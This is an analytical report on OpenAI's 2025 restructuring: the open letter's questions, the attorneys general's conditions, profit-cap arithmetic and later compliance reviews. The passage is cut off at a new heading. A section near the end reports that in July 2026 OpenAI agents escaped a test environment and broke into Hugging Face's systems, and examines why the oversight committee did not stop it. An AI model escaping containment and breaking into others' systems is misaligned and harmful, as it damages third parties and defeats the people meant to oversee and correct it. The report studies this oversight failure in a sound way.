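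The signatories published the new letter at 6 a.m. Eastern time on Monday 4 August 2025, according to Encode, as OpenAI prepared to release GPT-5. They asked for information and did not call for a halt to the restructuring. Al-Sibai's *Top AI Experts Concerned That OpenAI Has Betrayed Humankind* quotes them writing to OpenAI as "legal beneficiaries of your charitable mission" and requesting "at least a basic level of transparency" about its legal commitments to the public.

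Anyone could sign the letter, and The Midas Project counted more than 10,000 people who did. The number is a rough sign of public interest, since people could sign without knowing much about the case.

### Both sides of the table

The signatories complained that OpenAI was "sitting on both sides of the table in a closed boardroom". The nonprofit's rights to profits above the caps, control of the business and a say over AGI were worth a great deal to the company's investors. In an ordinary sale, the seller holds out for a good price because the buyer has different owners. But the nonprofit's board also governed the company, and Altman sat on that board while running the business. If he won a larger stake for the nonprofit as a director, he would have less equity to offer investors and staff as chief executive.

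OpenAI could reply that most of its directors held no equity, that independent advisers would value the nonprofit's stake, and that two attorneys general were representing the public. These are real protections, and they make it too simple to say that only one party was at the table. But they all operated out of public view, so the people the nonprofit was supposed to benefit could not check the price or the terms until the deal was done.

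### The mission, the nonprofit's control and the directors' interests

The signatories first asked whether OpenAI would still have a legal duty to put its mission ahead of profit. OpenAI's lawyers had told Bonta in May that the new company's directors would balance the two, but outsiders did not know whether OpenAI would agree to a stronger duty. The strength of that duty would determine how much an attorney general could enforce.

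OpenAI answered in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, which it filed on 28 October. The directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues, but on everything else they balance it against other interests. Not for Private Gain regretted that the mission-only rule did not explicitly cover other decisions in which profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

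The second question was how much management control the nonprofit would keep. OpenAI had said that the nonprofit would appoint and remove the PBC's directors, but had not said whether it could also block a dangerous product before release.

The October documents settled this in broad terms. The nonprofit lost its general power to run the business, but its Safety and Security Committee, a group of its directors that reviews safety practices, can halt the release of a model. The details are harder to find. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) defines the committee's powers by reference to a board resolution of 15 September 2024. In November 2025, Not for Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to publish that resolution. OpenAI promised to send the state the contract that gives the committee its approval right, but did not promise to publish it.

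Third, the signatories asked about the financial interests of the nonprofit's directors. Press reports had conflicted on whether Altman would receive shares, and The Midas Project's *The OpenAI Files* (2025) had listed conflicts of interest among its four main concerns about the company. The answer could have affected the legal position as well as public opinion, since under *Oberly* directors with a personal stake must prove that a deal is fair.

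The October terms did not resolve this question. OpenAI agreed with the California Attorney General that most of the PBC's directors would be independent, meaning they would not work for the company or have any relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The PBC's own board decides who meets that test. The memorandum's 28 paragraphs do not address the shares that individual directors hold or might receive. Not for Private Gain raised the concern that OpenAI already counted some directors as independent although they had dealings with the company through other organisations.

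### Profit caps, AGI and the Charter

OpenAI had already partly answered the fourth question, about profit caps, when it announced in May that it would remove them. The public did not know how high the caps were for each group of investors, or what the nonprofit would receive for giving up the profits above them.

In October the nonprofit received 26 percent of the PBC, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant, which is a right to further shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Whether this was a good exchange depends on the old caps. Suppose that OpenAI eventually pays out $3 trillion to everyone with a stake in it, and leave aside the warrant, the nonprofit's small earlier stake and any later dilution of its shares:

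| Total the old caps would have let investors and staff keep | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share at 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $2 trillion | $780 billion |
| $2.5 trillion | $500 billion | $780 billion |

The exchange would have cost the public more than a trillion dollars if the caps were low, but the public would have gained if they were high. By November 2025, OpenAI had not disclosed the caps or the number of shares the warrant covered, and Not for Private Gain concluded that it could not fully assess the deal.

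The fifth question was whether OpenAI would sell AGI once it had built it. The nonprofit's freedom to decide this depended on OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which still excluded AGI. Encode pointed to recent reports that the two companies were renegotiating the contract.

OpenAI answered on 28 October in a post about its new agreement with Microsoft, whose rights no longer exclude AGI. The nonprofit kept no special authority over AGI beyond its powers over safety and the choice of directors. It could presumably still stop the release of an unsafe AGI, but it could not hold back a safe one in order to share the benefits differently. Not for Private Gain called this "a poignant loss" and said nonprofit control of AGI would have been hard to combine with OpenAI's plan to list its shares.

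Sixth, the signatories asked whether OpenAI would recommit to its Charter, including the stop-and-assist commitment. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website, but in May Not for Private Gain had marked its future as "unknown". Without the Charter, the new company would have no public promise not to race a safer rival to AGI.

OpenAI agreed in October that the PBC would publish the Charter as its principles for carrying out the mission. This answers the signatories' question as worded. But the Charter is not part of the PBC's certificate of incorporation, so Not for Private Gain did not think the stop-and-assist commitment legally bound the company, and asked OpenAI to explain how it would apply the commitment.

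### The operating agreement

The last question was whether OpenAI would release the LLC's operating agreement, which outsiders knew only from excerpts, along with any estimates of profits above the caps. OpenAI had told US tax authorities since its founding that any member of the public could read its governing documents, financial statements and conflict-of-interest rules. When WIRED asked for them, it received only a narrow financial statement, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI quietly scrapped a promise to disclose key documents to the public*. A spokesperson said OpenAI had followed industry practice since 2022 by not distributing further internal documents.

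The request to publish the operating agreement was the hardest to refuse reasonably, because the agreement already existed. Most of the other questions were about the future, and in August OpenAI could fairly have said that it was still negotiating with Microsoft and two states. OpenAI may have owed its investors confidentiality about some of the agreement's terms, but it could have removed those passages and published the rest.

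Judging the other answers also required the agreement, because it showed how much power the nonprofit had before it gave any up. OpenAI did not promise California that it would publish the agreement. In November the organisers were still using a 2023 press report for the size of the nonprofit's old stake.

### OpenAI's reply and the subpoenas

OpenAI does not seem to have answered the seven questions directly. When The Verge recorded a podcast episode about EyesOnOpenAI, OpenAI declined to comment and pointed to Altman's May post, in which he promised the "largest and most effective nonprofit in history". His promise was about the nonprofit's size and good works, but most of the questions were about its legal powers.

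In the same month as the letter, OpenAI subpoenaed some of the groups behind it as part of its defence against Musk's lawsuit. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) dates The Midas Project's subpoena to 19 August, when a man knocked at the home of Tyler Johnston, its founder and only employee. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) places two more in early August, one to Encode and one to Nathan Calvin personally. Calvin went public in October, after California had enacted SB 53, a law on transparency and whistleblowing at large AI companies. In a post that Zvi reproduced in *OpenAI #15*, he said OpenAI had demanded all his private communications about the bill. At least seven nonprofits reported subpoenas, and six of them had no part in the case, according to Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's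 chief strategy officer, said the company was looking for conflicts of interest and links to competitors, and that Encode had taken Musk's side early on, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. The groups denied that Musk had funded them, and Johnston complained in *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* that insurers had refused to cover The Midas Project after news of the subpoena. Kwon's explanation makes some sense for Encode, which had filed a brief in the lawsuit, but it does not easily explain the demand for messages about SB 53. Some of OpenAI's own staff were uneasy, including Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, who wrote that "this doesn't seem great", according to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025).

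### Disclosure without a right to sue

The signatories could not have gone to court over OpenAI's answers, but they could have used published answers to help the officials who could. In the memorandum, California Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was "expressly and solely relying" on OpenAI's information and promises in agreeing not to object. His office could demand evidence under oath, but it could not know which facts were missing. If OpenAI had published the old caps and its profit forecasts in August, a former employee who remembered different terms or an economist who found a mistake could have told Bonta before his office signed.

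Detailed answers would also have been useful later, because judges may hold a charity to its own public statements, as they did in *Queen of Angels*. This gives a company a reason to say as little as possible, since a promise of "control" is easier to keep than a list of decisions that the nonprofit can overrule.

However, disclosure alone does not change a decision. OpenAI announced in May that it would remove the profit caps, and then did. It agreed to the mission-first rule for safety and the promise about the Charter in negotiations with the two attorneys general, who could have gone to court if it had refused.

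In July 2026 EyesOnOpenAI wrote in Fortune (2026) that it had also urged the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, to ensure that OpenAI fully disclosed its governance risks before selling shares to the public. The coalition expected OpenAI to be the first business controlled by a charity to go public. A company that lists its shares must describe the main risks to investors, who can sue if it misleads them, so OpenAI could not ignore such questions as easily as it had ignored an open letter. But investors and the nonprofit's beneficiaries want to know different things. For example, the nonprofit's power to halt a model's release protects the public but is a risk to shareholders.

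## How the attorneys general responded, and what they required

Neither attorney general seems to have replied publicly to the letters. Bonta and Jennings questioned OpenAI directly, and most of what they wanted from the company became public in late October 2025, when they published their conditions for allowing the restructuring.

### Two reviews, mostly out of sight

Jennings dates her review from 9 October 2024, soon after the first news of OpenAI's plan. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, she sought from then on to ensure that the mission came before the PBC's financial interests, that the nonprofit kept control, and that it got fair treatment in both money and access to OpenAI's technology. If so, she held the signatories' main position six months before they wrote to her. But her office published this account after the negotiations ended, so it may make her position look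 more settled than it was.

Bonta's dates are harder to reconcile with the public record. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes an investigation lasting a year and a half, which would have begun in about April 2024. Reuters first reported the plan in September 2024, and the first public sign of the California review is the information request from that December. Bonta may have rounded up, or his lawyers may have begun looking at OpenAI for another reason. Public Citizen had been writing letters about the company's nonprofit status since January 2024.

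On 14 April 2025, three days before the signatories sent their first letter, Bonta's office refused to join Musk's lawsuit. It doubted his motives but left open whether OpenAI's plan was lawful. Tong reported that Musk's lawyer replied the next day that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed unchanged, and that labour groups, charities and former employees also opposed the plan. The office continued its own review, and by refusing to join Musk it kept control of any settlement with OpenAI.

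OpenAI changed its plan three weeks later. Jennings then spent the months until October examining the new one.

### The warning of 5 September 2025

On 25 August a bipartisan group of 44 attorneys general warned OpenAI and other technology companies about chatbots that hold sexual or manipulative conversations with children. Bonta and Jennings also met OpenAI's legal team in Wilmington, Delaware, in the first week of September and sent a joint letter to its board on 5 September. WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* quotes their response to the suicide of a 16-year-old Californian who had talked at length with ChatGPT, and to a murder-suicide in Connecticut: "Whatever safeguards were in place did not work."

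The California and Delaware attorneys general could invoke charity law as well as the consumer protection law available to any attorney general. They wrote that OpenAI's mission required it to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce this. According to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter*, they also reminded the board that its recapitalization plan "is subject to review". Their letter was the clearest public sign before October of how they understood the mission. The April letter had focused on who would control AGI, while the two officials thought the same charitable purpose already covered teenagers using ChatGPT.

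Later that month Bonta said he was encouraged by OpenAI's response, which included parental controls and software to predict a user's age. He also noted, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025), that the company had a reason beyond user safety to make such changes, because both offices were still reviewing its restructuring. In the October terms, OpenAI promised to continue measures that reduce risks "to teens and others", but the promise sets no standard for those measures, so it would be hard to enforce.

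### Two documents with nearly the same terms

OpenAI gave formal notice of the recapitalization on 10 and 13 October 2025. Elizabeth Kim, a senior assistant attorney general, and Renny Hwang, OpenAI's deputy general counsel, signed the California memorandum, dated 27 October. Jennings issued her Statement of No Objection the next day. OpenAI announced the same day that it had completed the restructuring, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. The two sides had probably done most of their bargaining before the formal notice, since two weeks is very little time to negotiate a 28-paragraph agreement.

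Not for Private Gain (2026) compared the two documents paragraph by paragraph and counted 20 concessions, nearly all of which appear in both. Only California obtained a promise to keep the headquarters of the nonprofit and the PBC in the state, and a statement that the nonprofit holds charitable assets there for Californians' benefit.

California's document also resembles an economic development deal in places. Six of its nine introductory clauses concern jobs, tax revenue or other benefits that OpenAI brings to the state. These clauses impose no duties, and OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in California does not apply if the nonprofit's mission or the directors' duties require a move. Still, the clauses fit poorly with *Holt*, in which the California Supreme Court held that a general public benefit cannot justify diverting a charity from its purpose.

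### Class N stock

The nonprofit controls the PBC through a special class of shares, Class N. As long as it holds them, it has the power over the PBC's directors that OpenAI promised Bonta in May. This power does not depend on how many ordinary shares the nonprofit owns, so it could sell much of its financial stake to pay for grants and still choose the board.

The nonprofit has the "sole" power to appoint directors but "the power" to remove them. Other shareholders may therefore be able to vote a director out, although only the nonprofit could name the replacement.

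Under the memorandum, the PBC also needs the nonprofit's written approval for six kinds of action:

- amending its corporate governance guidelines
- changing the article of its certificate that states the mission
- selling the company or its material assets
- issuing more Class N shares
- creating most new kinds of share that carry a vote on directors
- changing its certificate or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N holder for harm

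These approvals address a request in the May follow-up that nobody be able to amend or dilute the nonprofit's powers later. They will matter most if OpenAI sells shares to the public, which Altman called "the most likely path" on the day the restructuring closed. However, the nonprofit's own board may give up its Class N shares. Most of its members also sit on the PBC's board, so that decision would rest largely with people whom the nonprofit's control is meant to check.

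Public Citizen's Weissman objected to this sort of arrangement, arguing that two classes of shares would protect the company's management from "any meaningful accountability" because ordinary shareholders could not vote them out. His objection is strong if the nonprofit's directors are loyal to management, but independent directors can replace the company's board themselves.

### Mission-only decisions and the power to halt a release

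The biggest change for the PBC's directors is the mission-only rule on safety and security. On these issues they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The rule is in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, where the May follow-up had proposed putting a mission-first duty.

The memorandum relies on section 141(a) of Delaware's general corporation law to depart from the balancing rule in the public benefit corporation statute. Section 141(a) lets a certificate of incorporation depart from the usual rule that the board runs the company. The memorandum does not explain how the two provisions interact, and a shareholder who lost money through a safety delay might try to take advantage of that omission.

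The SSC enforces the rule in practice and can halt a release even if the model is within the risk thresholds that would normally allow its release. The PBC and the nonprofit must also sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions.

Under the October terms, the PBC's directors are not allowed to consider the revenue from the earlier example of a $3 billion model that could help a criminal break into a bank's network, and the SSC can hold the model back regardless of their decision. On this one question, the nonprofit keeps close to the same power it had over the LLC.

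Some of the terms are less clear. The memorandum does not define a safety or security issue, so directors and managers inside OpenAI will be the first to decide whether the rule applies. The approval right must be "consistent with current practice", but outsiders do not know what that practice was. The memorandum expressly lets the committee halt releases but not training runs or internal tests, though the committee's general oversight covers model development. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal evaluation, before any release.

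### Directors, reports and notice

The chair of the SSC, initially Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board. He may attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees, and he receives the material its directors regularly receive, plus anything extra they get on safety. By late October 2026, a year after the recapitalization, a second director must serve only on the nonprofit's board.

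The two states describe this second seat differently. Delaware's announcement requires at least two directors, including Kolter, who do not sit on the PBC's board. California's memorandum calls for one "current" nonprofit director, which, read literally, means someone already on both boards must leave the PBC's. Under either version, directors on both boards keep a large majority of the nonprofit's board, since it had ten members in September 2026. Two directors without duties to the PBC could still advise the rest when the charity and the company disagree, and could decide a matter on which the others had a conflict.

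Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on the two sets of duties. This is a modest safeguard against directors adopting the PBC's point of view, because the PBC's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training. Only independent directors may sit on the PBC's committees on audit and risk, pay, and nominations.

A separate contract requires the PBC to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, technology and research access it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. On paper, this is a strong answer to the signatories' complaint that part-time directors could not oversee a company with thousands of employees, but the board gets this help only if it asks.

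The PBC must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. The PBC statute requires a report only every two years, and only to shareholders. The two states did not specify what the public report should contain.

Several other terms keep the offices informed. Members of a nonprofit board committee must be available to meet California's lawyers twice a year, and senior PBC staff four times a year. The 21 days' notice covers a change of control, a change of the PBC's mission, a material cut in the rights of the Class N shares and, in California's version, a move of either headquarters out of the state. The notice does not count until it includes all the material facts. Bonta's office may hire experts to study it at the nonprofit's expense.

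The memorandum gives Bonta notice, but no veto, if the nonprofit decides to give up control. Once notified, he would have three weeks to persuade it to reconsider or go to court. He could also reopen the original agreement, because his promise not to object depended on OpenAI having disclosed all material facts, and he "expressly reserves all rights". Neither party can end the memorandum without the other's written consent.

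The parties also agreed that the memorandum would not determine anyone's rights in other lawsuits. OpenAI has nonetheless cited the October agreements in its dispute with Musk. In April 2026, weeks before the trial of Musk's case, Jason Kwon wrote to both attorneys general asking them to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", NDTV Profit reported. He told them that the lawsuit threatened the agreements. Bonta's spokesperson said the office was reviewing the letter.

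### The demands and the result

The table compares the October terms with the six safeguards in Not for Private Gain's April letter, *An Open Letter* (2025), and with the changes proposed in the May follow-up.

| Demand | Result | What the October terms provide |
|---|---|---|
| **April:** profit comes second to the mission | Partly met | The mission alone counts in safety and security decisions. Directors balance it with other interests elsewhere. |
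| **April:** leaders owe the mission a duty that the attorneys general can enforce | Partly met | The nonprofit's directors still owe it. The PBC's directors, who now run the business, owe a different duty. |
| **April:** investors' profits stay capped | Dropped | The nonprofit receives ordinary shares and a warrant instead. |
| **April:** most directors are independent | Met | Most of the PBC's directors must be independent, as judged by the PBC's board. |
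| **April:** AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Dropped | The nonprofit has no special claim to AGI. |
| **April:** the stop-and-assist commitment survives | Partly met | The PBC must publish the Charter, but its certificate does not include it. |
| **May:** the certificate puts the mission first | Partly met | It does so for safety and security only. |
| **May:** the nonprofit keeps at least its powers over the LLC | Partly met | It can dismiss directors and halt releases, but it has no stated power to dismiss executives or manage the business. |
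| **May, as an alternative:** the certificate creates another enforcer | Dropped | California can enforce the memorandum in court, which does part of the same work. |

Some of these verdicts are generous. "Met" on independence is judged against the commitment in the April table, not the stricter test the signatories proposed for a repaired board. The verdict on AGI is slightly harsh, because AGI's arrival still has one consequence. Microsoft may use OpenAI's confidential research methods only until AGI is verified or 2030, whichever comes first, according to Fortune (2025).

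The signatories' first request in April was for an investigation, and both offices conducted one. But neither the memorandum nor Delaware's announcement answers their questions about what alternatives the board had considered, which directors took part, or how far investors had pressed for the original plan. The signatories had also asked the offices to remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the decision. The October terms remove nobody, and outsiders cannot tell whether the offices cleared the directors or decided that the new terms made it unnecessary to decide whether they had done anything wrong.

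### An illustration: what the nonprofit gave up with the caps

The loss of the profit caps is the largest item marked "dropped", and its cost depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose that OpenAI eventually pays out a total value *V* and that the old caps let investors and staff keep at most *C* of it. Above that level the nonprofit would have received *V − C*. With a share *s* of the equity it receives *sV*. The caps pay the nonprofit more when

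*V − C > sV*, which is the same as *V > C / (1 − s)*.

When the recapitalization closed, the nonprofit's 26 percent stake implied that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. OpenAI has not disclosed *C*, so the $1 trillion used here is an assumption. The threshold is then $1 trillion divided by 0.74, or about $1.35 trillion.

| Total value paid out | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share at 26 percent |
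|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | About $350 billion | About $350 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The shares are better for the charity than the profit caps if OpenAI becomes one of the world's largest companies, but not if it grows well beyond that.

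A director comparing the shares with the caps would also need to know how likely each outcome is. Suppose the company will be worth either $500 billion or $5 trillion. The shares would leave the nonprofit $130 billion better off than the caps at the lower value and $2.7 trillion worse off at the higher one. On average, the caps are worth more if the chance of the higher value exceeds about 4.6 percent. OpenAI's leaders have often spoken as if that chance were much higher.

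The illustration leaves out several points in favour of the new arrangement. The nonprofit can sell shares and spend the money now, while the excess above the caps might have taken decades to arrive, if it came at all. It also holds the warrant. The caps were reportedly due to rise by 20 percent a year, and five annual increases would raise $1 trillion to about $2.5 trillion and the threshold to about $3.4 trillion. However, new investors dilute the nonprofit's 26 percent stake. Not for Private Gain calculates that OpenAI's March 2026 fundraising round would have cut it to 22.3 percent if all the money bought new shares.

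The two offices had figures that would have replaced these guesses. Jennings had Moelis analyse the transaction, and Bonta agreed not to object, relying on a statement that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Neither the memorandum nor Delaware's announcement includes the caps or the forecasts behind that conclusion.

### Did the letters make a difference?

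OpenAI attributed its May reversal to talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general. Jennings's office attributed it to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. Both had a motive to credit the attorneys general, since OpenAI still needed their consent and the officials wanted to show results. But the two accounts agree, and neither mentions the April letter.

The "civic leaders" might include some of the signatories, though OpenAI probably meant others. On 15 April, two days before the signatories wrote, it had named the advisers to a new commission on its charitable work, including Dolores Huerta, who co-founded the United Farm Workers union, and Robert Ross, who had led a large Californian health foundation. OpenAI's 13-page letter to Bonta in May described this commission at length but did not mention the April letter. That omission is weaker evidence than an acknowledgement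 would have been, because a company has little reason to credit its critics.

The timing could reflect the letter's influence, but it also fits other explanations. OpenAI reversed itself 18 days after the letter reached the two offices and OpenAI's directors, and 12 days after it became public. By then Jennings had been reviewing the plan for almost seven months. The Financial Times had also reported in February, two months before the letter, on special voting rights for the nonprofit, the basic idea behind Class N stock.

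Musk may also have contributed to the outcome, although he won nothing from either state. His bid gave OpenAI a reason to keep voting power with allies, and his lawsuit made the first plan riskier to pursue. Investors contributed as well, because they cared more about ordinary shares than about who chose the directors. Once OpenAI knew that, it had much less to lose by keeping the nonprofit in control.

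Other critics had also written first. The California coalition sent its petition on 9 April, objecting to the nonprofit's loss of control as well as the price of its assets. Public Citizen, the most persistent correspondent, had sent five letters by the end of 2024. It wanted the two offices to dissolve the nonprofit or move its wealth to independent charities, and its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged them to reject the revised plan and the nonprofit's stake of about $100 billion. The attorneys general did none of this. They seem to have acted on outside advice only where it agreed with their own aims.

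Comparing the terms with the letters gives better evidence than the dates do. OpenAI had already offered Bonta some of the October terms in its letter of 15 May, including the nonprofit's power to choose and dismiss the PBC's directors. The May follow-up had asked for a power of removal three days earlier, but a board is unlikely to have decided something so basic that quickly. The October documents also contain terms that OpenAI's May letter did not: the mission-only rule, the published Charter, the independent majority on the PBC's board, the second nonprofit-only director, the annual public reports and the notice periods. Either the summer's negotiations produced these terms, or OpenAI had planned them but not yet told the state in writing.

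Three of those additions match the signatories' requests: a mission-first duty in the certificate, the Charter and an independent majority. The others look like the offices' own work. Neither the April letter nor the follow-up proposed a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, and neither discussed the SSC, teenage users or the location of OpenAI's headquarters. The restructuring removed the profit caps and the nonprofit's claim to AGI, and the offices had not listed keeping either among their aims.

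That pattern suggests the letters did more to support the offices' existing demands than to add new ones. The mission-only rule is the most likely exception. Jennings says she wanted the mission to come first from the start, but Not for Private Gain had explained in May why control of the board would not achieve that, and had said the fix belonged in the certificate of incorporation. Five months later the rule was in the certificate, but it covered only safety and security issues. Her office had its own Delaware lawyers, who could have found the same solution, so even here the letter's influence is probable at best.

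## How the letter's authors and the states checked OpenAI's compliance

Tyler Whitmer and his colleagues judged the October 2025 deal differently depending on what they compared it with. In November 2025 Not For Private Gain called it "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but also "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan. In an interview on 4 November, Whitmer said the deal looked good compared with OpenAI's long record of acting like an ordinary business, but was "in some sense a catastrophe" compared with what OpenAI had set out to be in 2015. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain still called the restructuring "a major loss for the public", though the nonprofit had kept one critical responsibility, overseeing safety and security.

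That responsibility belongs to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which at the time of the interview had four part-time members and no permanent staff. Whitmer doubted that they would dare to block a release worth billions of dollars. He planned to watch whether the nonprofit hired people to help them, whether its next director knew about AI safety, and how much OpenAI published. He also thought the agreements now let both attorneys general sue over the written terms as well as under charity law.

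### Twenty terms, judged from outside

In September 2026, Not for Private Gain rated OpenAI's compliance with all 20 terms. The five lawyers and advocates who signed the report worked from public evidence, such as OpenAI's posts, news articles and the transcript of Musk's trial. Unlike the attorneys general's offices, they could not demand documents.

| Rating | Number | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Headquarters in California; control through Class N stock; an unchanged mission; the published Charter; the SSC's power to halt releases |
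| Presumed compliant | 8 | Nonprofit directors' duties; charitable assets in California; the nonprofit's approval of six kinds of action; the SSC's oversight and approval right; a chair who stays off the PBC's board; meetings with the two offices; 21 days' notice; training for directors on both boards |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only decisions on safety and security; staff and resources for the nonprofit; an independent majority on the PBC's board |
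| Uncertain | 1 | Governance policies and three committees of independent directors |
| To be determined | 2 | A second nonprofit-only director; an annual public report |

Thirteen of the 20 ratings are favourable, but eight of those are presumptions. For example, OpenAI's leaders must meet the attorneys general's staff regularly, but nothing about those meetings is public, so an outsider would have had to give the same rating if they had never taken place. The five firm ratings mostly concern things anybody can look up, such as an address, a class of shares or a web page. Only one of the five, on the SSC's power to halt releases, depends on what people inside OpenAI did.

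The "potentially noncompliant" ratings are suspicions, and the one about the board depends on how independence is defined. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the company easily complies under a narrow definition. But Not for Private Gain counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Altman has invested in OpenAI's partners and suppliers. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, a major customer, and Adebayo Ogunlesi's firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, lead the financial companies Nubank and BNY, both customers too.

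In September 2026 the PBC's board had nine members, so an independent majority needed five independent directors. If all six ties are disqualifying, only three directors are independent. If buying OpenAI's products does not disqualify Vélez and Vince, five are independent and the company complies. California's memorandum leaves that judgment to the PBC's board, so an attorney general has little to enforce unless the board judged in bad faith.

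Some of the other ties involve far more money. According to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, and Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras. Altman's stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI were worth more than $2 billion. Such stakes can give a director an interest in OpenAI's growth even if he owns no shares in it.

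The two reviews disagree about whether OpenAI's mission changed. Not for Private Gain rated it unchanged, while the *OpenAI Report Card* accuses OpenAI of quietly dropping "safety" from it during the restructuring. The purpose in the 2020 articles does not contain that word, so the change is probably in how OpenAI has described its mission elsewhere, and it does not show a breach of the memorandum.

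### Two delayed models and no visible staff

The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers is the testimony of its chair, Zico Kolter, in Musk's case in May 2026. He said that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice, and that its requests for more information before a final review had held models back on many other occasions. He also said that nobody at the company had resisted.

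Kolter gave this testimony under oath, which makes it better evidence than a company blog post, though he had an interest in showing that his committee works. It partly answers Whitmer's doubt about the members' nerve. But it leaves out which models they delayed, for how long and why, and waiting a week for a test result would be very different from refusing a profitable release. The SSC's powers go back to a board resolution of September 2024, so one or both delays may have happened before the October 2025 terms existed. If so, they show that the committee can act, but not that the terms changed anything.

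Less is known about the staff that the PBC has to provide. Kolter confirmed at the trial that the nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier. Not for Private Gain found that the announced hires worked on grants and general operations, and found no public evidence of anyone employed to help oversee the company. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. This does not prove a breach, because PBC employees may be helping the SSC under the support contract, which OpenAI has not published. But if the SSC relies on the company's own employees, it has no independent way to check what they tell it.

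Taylor's testimony adds to the concern. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he answered that the PBC does the research "and ensures safety", and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". His reply was accurate as an answer about research, but he chairs both boards and described the nonprofit's work without mentioning the oversight that the two states had negotiated.

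The nonprofit has also been slow to make grants. In March 2026, when its stake was worth close to $200 billion, it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. That is about 0.5 percent of the stake, whereas a private foundation would have to spend 5 percent, or roughly $10 billion. An organisation that had just hired its first employees could hardly have spent $10 billion well. However, Altman told an interviewer in August 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year, and Not for Private Gain argued that a charity whose leaders believe this should hurry.

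The group also suspected that the nonprofit was paying for things the company should fund. The nonprofit was a founding partner of RAISE US, a programme to help American workers adapt to AI, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft seemed to contribute from their businesses. OpenAI has also proposed that AI companies each give the federal government a 5 percent stake, but hasn't made clear whose shares it would use. If the shares came from the nonprofit, it would lose about a fifth of its holding, and OpenAI's other investors would lose nothing.

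### What the Hugging Face incident revealed about oversight

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test in late June but advised that stopping it "was not required", and they resumed testing after a server crash. They realised their own models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face reported it.

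The important questions for the restructuring agreements are who made those decisions and what the SSC knew. Not for Private Gain could not find out whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to contain the agents. If its members knew and let the testing continue, they used their powers badly. If they did not know, the nonprofit lacked the information it needed to oversee the company. In either case, the power to halt a release could not have helped.

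The incident is the main reason the group suspects that OpenAI has broken the mission-only rule. A violation would be difficult to prove because the rule binds the PBC's directors, and employees made the decisions that have become public. A state would need evidence that the directors approved the conditions or the pace of testing and considered revenue when they did. Careless engineering alone would not be enough, however serious its consequences.

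OpenAI said the SSC would oversee the company's investigation of the incident. The committee is the natural body to do this, but its own conduct also needs investigating.

Not for Private Gain also criticised OpenAI for inconsistently applying its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model is safe to release. In April 2025 OpenAI promised to review the framework at least once a year, but 17 months later the text still did not describe the two boards or the SSC's power to stop a release. OpenAI had also planned to add safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities before any model reached that level, but it designated its Astra model as critical in cyber operations without first updating the framework.

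OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra until it could meet stricter security requirements, and on 18 August it promised to revise the framework. The pause is evidence that the policy still restrained the company, though OpenAI was writing the detailed safeguards after it needed them.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI. It may matter more to regulators than the older Preparedness Framework, because under SB 53 a company can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Not for Private Gain found that the new document omits several promises in the Preparedness Framework, including a commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level. The older policy covers models that OpenAI uses only internally, while the new one mostly covers models it offers to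 outsiders. The group concluded that OpenAI had "walked back" its commitments, which is a little strong because the older policy remained in effect. But the omitted promises seem to carry no penalty under SB 53, and some of them concern the internal testing in which the July attack began.

### Paul Christiano joins the nonprofit's board

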